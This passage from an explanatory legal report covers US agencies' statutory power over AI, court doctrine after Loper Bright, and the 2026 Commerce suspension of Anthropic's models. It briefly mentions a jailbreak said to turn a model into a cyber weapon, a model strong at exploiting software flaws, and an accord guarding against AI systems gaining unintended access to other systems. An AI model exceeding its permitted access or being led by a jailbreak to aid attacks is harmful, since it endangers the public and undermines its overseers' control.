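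The SEC withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, on June 12, 2025, before any court had considered it. Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers* attributes the withdrawals to a shift away from regulation under the new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency would have to issue a new proposal to return to the subject.

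Brokers must still act in the best interest of retail customers when they recommend a trade, and advisers still owe their clients a duty of loyalty. But an app can encourage people to trade without clearly recommending anything, and the proposal would have covered that case. A narrower rule, limited to individual customers and to software that learns from the firm's revenue, would have covered such apps and been much easier to defend.

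### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years agencies had an advantage in disputes like these. Under Chevron, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another. The agency could later change its reading, and courts would still defer to it.

On June 28, 2024, six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute, and any other reading is "not permissible".

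The agency's view still counts as evidence. It is most useful when the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held it ever since, or when it depends on facts the agency knows well. The FCC issued its ruling 33 years after the robocall law, so the timing adds little weight. The ruling has to rest on the statute's wording, and a judge would ask what "artificial voice" meant in 1991. Speech synthesizers already existed then, so the term can reasonably cover a machine that talks.

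Loper Bright still allows Congress to expressly delegate choices to agencies. In the Supreme Court's three examples, Congress tells an agency to define a term, lets it fill in the details of a scheme, or uses a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The "any other such factor" clause behind the home valuation rule is a delegation of this type. The judge decides how far the delegation extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it, but does not choose the policy. Delegations must also satisfy the Constitution, which usually requires Congress to give the agency some guiding principle. In June 2025 the Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the FCC's power to collect money for telephone subsidies.

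The two agencies are in different positions largely because a delegation lets an agency choose policy, while an unclear word does not. The SEC could choose a policy on conflicts of interest and defend it as reasonable, as long as it stayed within the provision. The FCC has that freedom only where the robocall law grants it, for example in deciding which calls to exempt, and not in deciding what "artificial" means.

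A second decision also affects the FCC directly. Under the Hobbs Act, challengers generally have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review an FCC order. Many trial judges had concluded that any order that survived this period bound them. In McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, a clinic sued over unwanted faxes under the same 1991 act. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge followed the FCC.

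The Supreme Court reversed that result 6–3 on June 20, 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, the Court held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute themselves, while giving appropriate respect to the agency's view. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the FCC was right about online faxes. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that people who pass up the early challenge should not get another chance when someone sues them.

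A company that uses cloned voices can now argue in any robocall suit that the FCC was wrong, even though nobody challenged the ruling in 2024. The argument would probably fail because the FCC's reading of the act is sound. Courts are more likely to reject FCC positions that rest less on the act's wording. The FCC has treated text messages as calls for more than twenty years, but in the summer of 2025 a federal trial judge in Illinois held that a text is not a "telephone call" under the act's do-not-call provisions, while a judge in Oregon held that those provisions do cover texts. A company that texts customers in both states can no longer rely on the FCC for a single answer.

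### Powers of great consequence

In the rare cases when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, the major questions doctrine requires it to show "clear congressional authorization", because Congress is unlikely to grant such a power in vague or minor wording. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 against a plan to move power plants away from coal and in 2023 against the cancellation of student loans.

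The most important recent case is about tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency, and President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. They reasoned that "regulate" does not normally include taxing, that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it delegates the power to impose them, and that none of the other powers listed in the act raises revenue.

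Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Tariffs lawful? | View of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | It applies, even to emergencies and to foreign affairs |
| Gorsuch | No | It applies, as a rule that protects Congress's powers and demands a clear statement |
| Barrett | No | It applies, as part of reading a text in context with common sense |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The case did not need it, because ordinary interpretation gave the answer |
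| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not extend to foreign affairs, and the act authorizes tariffs anyway |

Lawyers disagree about what this means for agencies. In *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects challengers to use Roberts's reasoning against other emergency and trade powers, and against any agency that suddenly finds a large power in a decades-old statute. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University counts at least five justices, and probably six, who take a narrower view. On that view, the major questions doctrine applies only if the claimed power is unheralded, would transform the agency's role and has great economic and political significance, so a rule would not trigger it just by being costly.

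Sarinsky's count includes the three justices who would not use the doctrine at all, so it is not a majority for a single test. It is still a fair prediction of how the Court would vote, since those three are even less likely to apply the doctrine to an ordinary rule. The Regulatory Review also concludes that the doctrine looks more tenuous after the tariff case.

As of early December 2026, the Supreme Court does not appear to have applied the doctrine again, but lower courts still use it. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* describes a federal trial court in Pennsylvania that relied on it to reject the government's claim that it could detain undocumented immigrants without bond hearings, however long they had lived in the country. The article suggests that the Supreme Court may set the doctrine aside for a while. According to an essay by Kristen Eichensehr, summarized in Legal Theory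 Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026), the doctrine's place in foreign affairs is especially uncertain.

### The dispute over what agencies can still do

Some lawyers think these decisions prevent most federal regulation of AI without a new statute. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The argument could easily extend to other AI rules, because challengers can call almost any use of an old statute on AI unheralded, and can call it significant because AI affects so much of the economy. Congress seldom passes technology laws and cannot foresee what the next model will do. At the Supreme Court's January 2024 argument over Chevron, Justice Kagan used a future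 AI law as an example of a statute whose gaps she thought experts should fill rather than judges.

Win or lose, an agency may also wait years to learn whether its reading of a statute is the best one. After McLaughlin, it may get different answers from different trial courts, so an agency with a small staff may decide not to act on its reading.

The opposing argument is that the decisions require only that a statute's words fit the harm an agency wants to prevent. The FCC needed no deference, because a talking machine is an easy example of an artificial voice and the act is about unwanted automated calls. Applying an old ban to a new tool does not transform an agency's role. The judges also objected to the size and novelty of a power rather than to the technology involved, and the tariff ruling did not involve technology.

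The rules also restrict agencies that want to regulate less. The judge reviewing the CFPB's narrower reading of the lending discrimination law gives it no deference, and courts would give none to the FTC's suggestion that its ban on deception overrides state AI laws.

The argument about fit describes the decisions better, but it is only partly reassuring because most old statutes fit particular uses of AI, such as phone calls or loans, and fit poorly when the harm comes from a model's general abilities. In those cases, the first group of lawyers is largely right that agencies have little statutory text to rely on.

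### A test for any claimed power

A reader who hears that an agency will use an existing law on AI can check the claim with four questions:

1. **The words.** Would an ordinary reader of the statute, when Congress passed it, have understood the words to describe this conduct?
2. **Any delegation.** Has Congress openly told the agency to define the term or fill in the standard, and does this rule stay within that instruction?
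3. **The scale.** How many firms and how much money would the rule affect, and would it give the agency a new role?
4. **Past practice.** Has the agency used the statute in a similar way before, and has it kept to the same reading?

| | FCC on AI voices | SEC on predictive analytics | President on tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | A synthetic voice is "artificial" | A prompt chosen for the firm's revenue is a "conflict of interest", but an impartial spreadsheet is not | "Regulate" does not normally mean "tax" |
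| Delegation | Only for exemptions and similar details | Express, though one court limits it to retail customers | Wide emergency powers, none of which mentions tariffs |
| Scale | One more way of making a robocall | Most software that brokers and advisers use with investors | Any product from any country at any rate |
| Past practice | Similar ruling in 2020 | Mostly disclosure, with a ban on some sales contests since 2019 | No tariffs under the act in almost 50 years |

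The statute's wording and the delegation matter most. Large scale is a warning sign mainly when past practice is also missing, as it was for the tariffs. Past practice is also missing for the export controls on Anthropic's models, which *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses as "unprecedented".

If the FCC claimed that the robocall law let it license every company that makes voice-cloning software, the claim would fail all four questions. The act regulates calls, not the software used to make them, and Congress let the FCC exempt some calls but did not let it license software makers. The license would cover film studios, audiobook publishers and makers of speech aids for people who cannot talk, none of which the FCC has ever regulated under this act. The same act does give the FCC a sound basis for requiring consent when one of those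 companies uses a cloned voice to phone people at home.

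## General-purpose models under export controls and voluntary testing

The robocall law covers calls made with a cloned voice but not the software that clones the voice, and most federal law on algorithms has the same limit. Congress wrote these statutes for relationships such as lender and applicant or hospital and patient. A lender or hospital that uses a general-purpose model therefore has duties to its applicants or patients that an agency can enforce. The company that built the model has no applicants or patients, so it often has no specific duty and no regulator.

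In 2026, several federal agencies designed a voluntary program for testing powerful AI models before release, and the Commerce Department used its export control authority to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released.

### From the developer to the bank

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and a cloud company rents out access to it. A national bank uses the model to read loan applicants' bank statements and pay suppliers' invoices.

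| Stage | Existing law that applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model | Export controls, if foreigners obtain the model's weights | No federal statute requires safety tests |
| The developer advertises it | The FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices; state consumer law | Dangers that involve no misleading claim and no injury to consumers |
| The cloud company rents it out | The same consumer laws; possibly bank regulators' power to examine suppliers | How the developer trained and tested the model |
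| The bank uses it | Lending discrimination law; examinations; guidance on third parties | Everyone else who uses the same model |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

Most of the law applies to the bank. If the model misreads the income of applicants who are paid in cash, the bank must still give accurate reasons for its refusals, and examiners can ask how it checks the figures. But examiners cannot order the developer to correct the model, which a hospital and thousands of other customers may also be using.

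Sector law also applies only when there is a regulated firm between the model and the harm. A bank is that firm when its own payment agent sends money to a thief, but there is no such firm when the thief uses a model himself to find a weakness in the bank's software. He is committing a crime, but no rule for banks or hospitals covers the model the developer sold him. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but Congress has passed nothing similar.

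### The June order on frontier models

The federal government became involved because of AI models' hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of these abilities. The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

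The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for those models. A developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer could also help choose those partners. The government might therefore see a model well over a month before the public does.

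The test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money.

Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security observed that the administration could not lawfully have required either without relying on a statute, and the order cites none.

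### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly available version with extra safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

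Although the letter did not bar Americans from using the models, Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it could not reliably tell its users' nationality. Even a good check would have left the company exposed. If a model had 50 million foreign users and the check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 50,000 people would have had forbidden access.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other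 public models could also find.

The free-market R Street Institute quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. That supports Anthropic's account, but the government does not appear to have published its own evidence. Some commentators suspected another motive because the Pentagon had been trying since February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the model's risks.

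The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said they did not need to approve a letter like this one, and no interagency review took place (S&P Global (2026)). Although the June order had given Commerce only a consulting role in a program that several departments were to build together, Commerce then took the most forceful action of the year on its own.

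The government restored access in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a June 26 letter let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and customers began to regain Fable 5 on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* lists what Anthropic offered, including access to models before release, information about jailbreaks and resources for joint research. Anthropic also added filters that blocked more hacking tasks and temporarily sent some routine coding requests to an older model.

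The episode affected regulated firms that had no part in the dispute. A bank whose payments agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model within hours. GovCon Wire reported that access had returned on Anthropic's own platforms while work to restore it continued on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so a bank using one of those clouds might have waited longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

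### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI first released it to a small group of partners at the government's request, having shared their names with officials, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

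The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

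Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and makes the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that no single step created a license, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product has little choice about "voluntary" requests. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

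Conner's description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, though two companies are a small sample. The system lacks most of what ordinary license applicants can expect, such as a published standard, a deadline and an appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime because the decision came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

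Conner also regards the June 12 letter as a stark contradiction of the June order. The letter contradicts the order's policy but probably not its text. Section 3(c) limits what the order itself authorizes, and section 5 preserves any power an agency already has by statute. Commerce was relying on such a statute.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the audits would be independent, that the companies promised to guard against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

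Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description of enforcement, since no statute backs the accord. But a company that publicly promises independent audits and then skips them could still face an ordinary deception case from the FTC or a state attorney general. Eight states sued OpenAI two weeks later, partly over its public statements about safety. The accord also goes beyond the June order in one respect, because its controls are not limited to hacking.

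### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", including information. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. These letters usually concern named buyers. Egan notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and that they often precede public rules.

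The June 12 letter, which Bloomberg published, cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first citation odd because the letter covered foreigners from every country and identified no military-intelligence use. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging-technology section requires.

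It is harder to determine whether anything left the country. When a customer in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent back. The regulations count as exports both sending an item abroad and "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export.

Commerce can argue that access to a model amounts to a release because of distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories did this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, not treating them as an export would leave a large gap in the controls.

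The regulations mostly support the opposite view. In 2016 Commerce explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard essay also compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Both are laborious ways to recover something the customer never received. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code.

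In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein cites the bill as a sign that the current statute doesn't clearly cover hosted software, though a 2026 bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in the 2018 statute.

He considers the weights the best fit for the statute, but a control limited to weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its foreign customers. Another theory treats each dangerous answer as controlled "technology", for example if it gave instructions for developing a cyber weapon already on the control list. That theory could justify blocking particular answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, including their answers about recipes and tax forms.

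Other export and sanctions powers are no better suited to general-purpose models. The Biden administration created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. The Treasury Department's sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but unlike the export act, it exempts "informational materials," which arguably include a model's answers.

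### Why courts may never decide

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce can therefore impose a control without notice and comment, and a company cannot bring the usual claim that an agency acted unlawfully or without good reasons. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but the Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that claims of plain excess seldom succeed. The Court's rule that judges must find the best reading of a statute is also based on the Administrative Procedure Act, so it is unclear how fully that rule applies here. A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, but its role in foreign affairs is uncertain.

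The company with the strongest case may also have the least reason to sue. Anthropic disagreed with the letter but complied and negotiated, and it had its models back in 18 days, sooner than most lawsuits reach a hearing. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. The next letter could therefore raise the same questions without a ruling as a guide.

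### What the export power cannot reach

Even a legally sound export control would cover only a small part of what can go wrong with a general-purpose model, because it governs what foreigners receive. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 throughout June.

Export controls are also unrelated to most of the harms that sector regulators handle. A model can rank job applicants unfairly, write fake reviews or encourage a teenager to harm himself without being exported. Commerce could in theory threaten a control to get a developer to fix such problems, but that would use a national security power for an unrelated purpose, and Commerce might be able to demand changes to a model's political answers in the same way. Conner raises that danger, pointing to the administration's earlier order against "woke AI".

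Open-weight models further limit what export controls can do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls have to apply before publication. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls and should regulate AI at home instead. Chinese laboratories release open-weight models that American export law does not control.

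### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department had earlier tried to use a different statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from companies about the industrial base for national defense. Section 4.2 of President Biden's order, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), relied on that act. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter on planned or current training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Developers would also have had to describe how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too.

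A company with 50,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. A threshold like this is easy to check before training starts, whereas the NSA's test requires a finished model. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a better training method can produce a more capable model below the threshold.

The Defense Production Act supported the proposal better than the export act supported the June 12 letter, because the proposal consisted mostly of demands for information, which the Defense Production Act clearly allows. Critics objected that Congress meant that law for studying industry, not for permanently supervising commercial software. The question never reached a court. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce did not finalize the rule.

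| | Proposed reporting rule | June framework | June 12 letter | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense Production Act | None cited | Export Control Reform Act | None |
| Developers covered | All above a computing threshold | Those that volunteer | One | Six |
| What it provides | Reports and test results | Access for up to 30 days | License requirement for foreigners' access | Promises of controls and audits |
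| Power to stop a release | No | No | Yes, for foreigners | No |
| Public text | Yes, with a comment period | No | Only through the press | Yes |

The proposed rule would have given the government early notice of a dangerous model but no way to act on it. The letter, by contrast, blocked a model that the government had already seen. Anthropic had worked with American and British officials for weeks before the launch, and its testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards.

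### The argument over a new statute

Some groups think voluntary testing and existing law are enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and that other leading developers have joined. It argues that developers could share any model with new abilities a few weeks early, and officials could respond through existing channels without a new law. The institute also warns that any power to approve models will become a political tool for whoever holds office next.

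The warning is persuasive, but it applies to the present arrangement at least as well as to a statute. Congress had not created a power to approve models, yet the administration removed one developer's products and decided when another could sell its own. Anthropic was also surprised despite voluntary testing, because the government had never committed to a standard that a tested model could pass.

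Arguments for a statute start from this problem. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must supply standards and a process. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favoritism. Conner wants any restriction to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly an override by Congress. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, stresses the lack of proportionate remedies. For instance, officials who find one flaw in a safeguard could give the developer a week to fix it or restrict a single feature.

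The agencies have already built part of what a statute would need. The order rules out a mandatory system, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, regards the government's benchmark as a foundation for a workable one.

Opponents object that requiring permission before publishing software may violate the First Amendment, so a license would need clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. They also object that a statute defining dangerous models by today's measures could soon be out of date. A new agency would be less independent than its supporters might hope, because after Trump v. Slaughter the President can probably dismiss its leaders at will. Deadlines, published reasons and access to courts would therefore protect developers better than a board with fixed terms.

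A more modest proposal would strengthen the sector regulators without regulating models directly. Congress could give the credit union regulator the power over vendors that it lacks. It could also give the health department access to a model's test results when hospitals use the model, or pay for new statisticians at the EEOC. These regulators know how to recognize a bad credit decision or a missed diagnosis, and they already have duties to enforce.

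Having each agency regulate the firms in its field is the best way to address discrimination, faulty medical software and most consumer fraud, which depend on how a firm uses a model. It does little to stop a thief who acts without a regulated firm. It could also burden developers if a dozen agencies each demanded the same test results in a different form, so the regulators would need a shared source of technical evidence, such as the Commerce Department's testing center. Supporters of a statute on dangerous model abilities can accept all of this, since the two proposals mostly address different harms.

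### Bills in Congress

No federal statute on testing or licensing frontier models appears to have passed by early December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Require evaluation of certain AI models before use | Introduced in 2025 |
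| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set transparency, assessment and security testing frameworks for frontier models | Discussion draft in 2026 |
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Begin to address oversight of frontier models and the power to restrict them | Introduced by August 2026 |

The Remote Access Security Act has advanced furthest, but it would strengthen the export power without adding the standards or court review that critics of the June 12 letter want. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for details of the unpublished framework.

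Executive Order 14434, signed on the day of the September accord, told the President's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". The proposal may also change the current definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).
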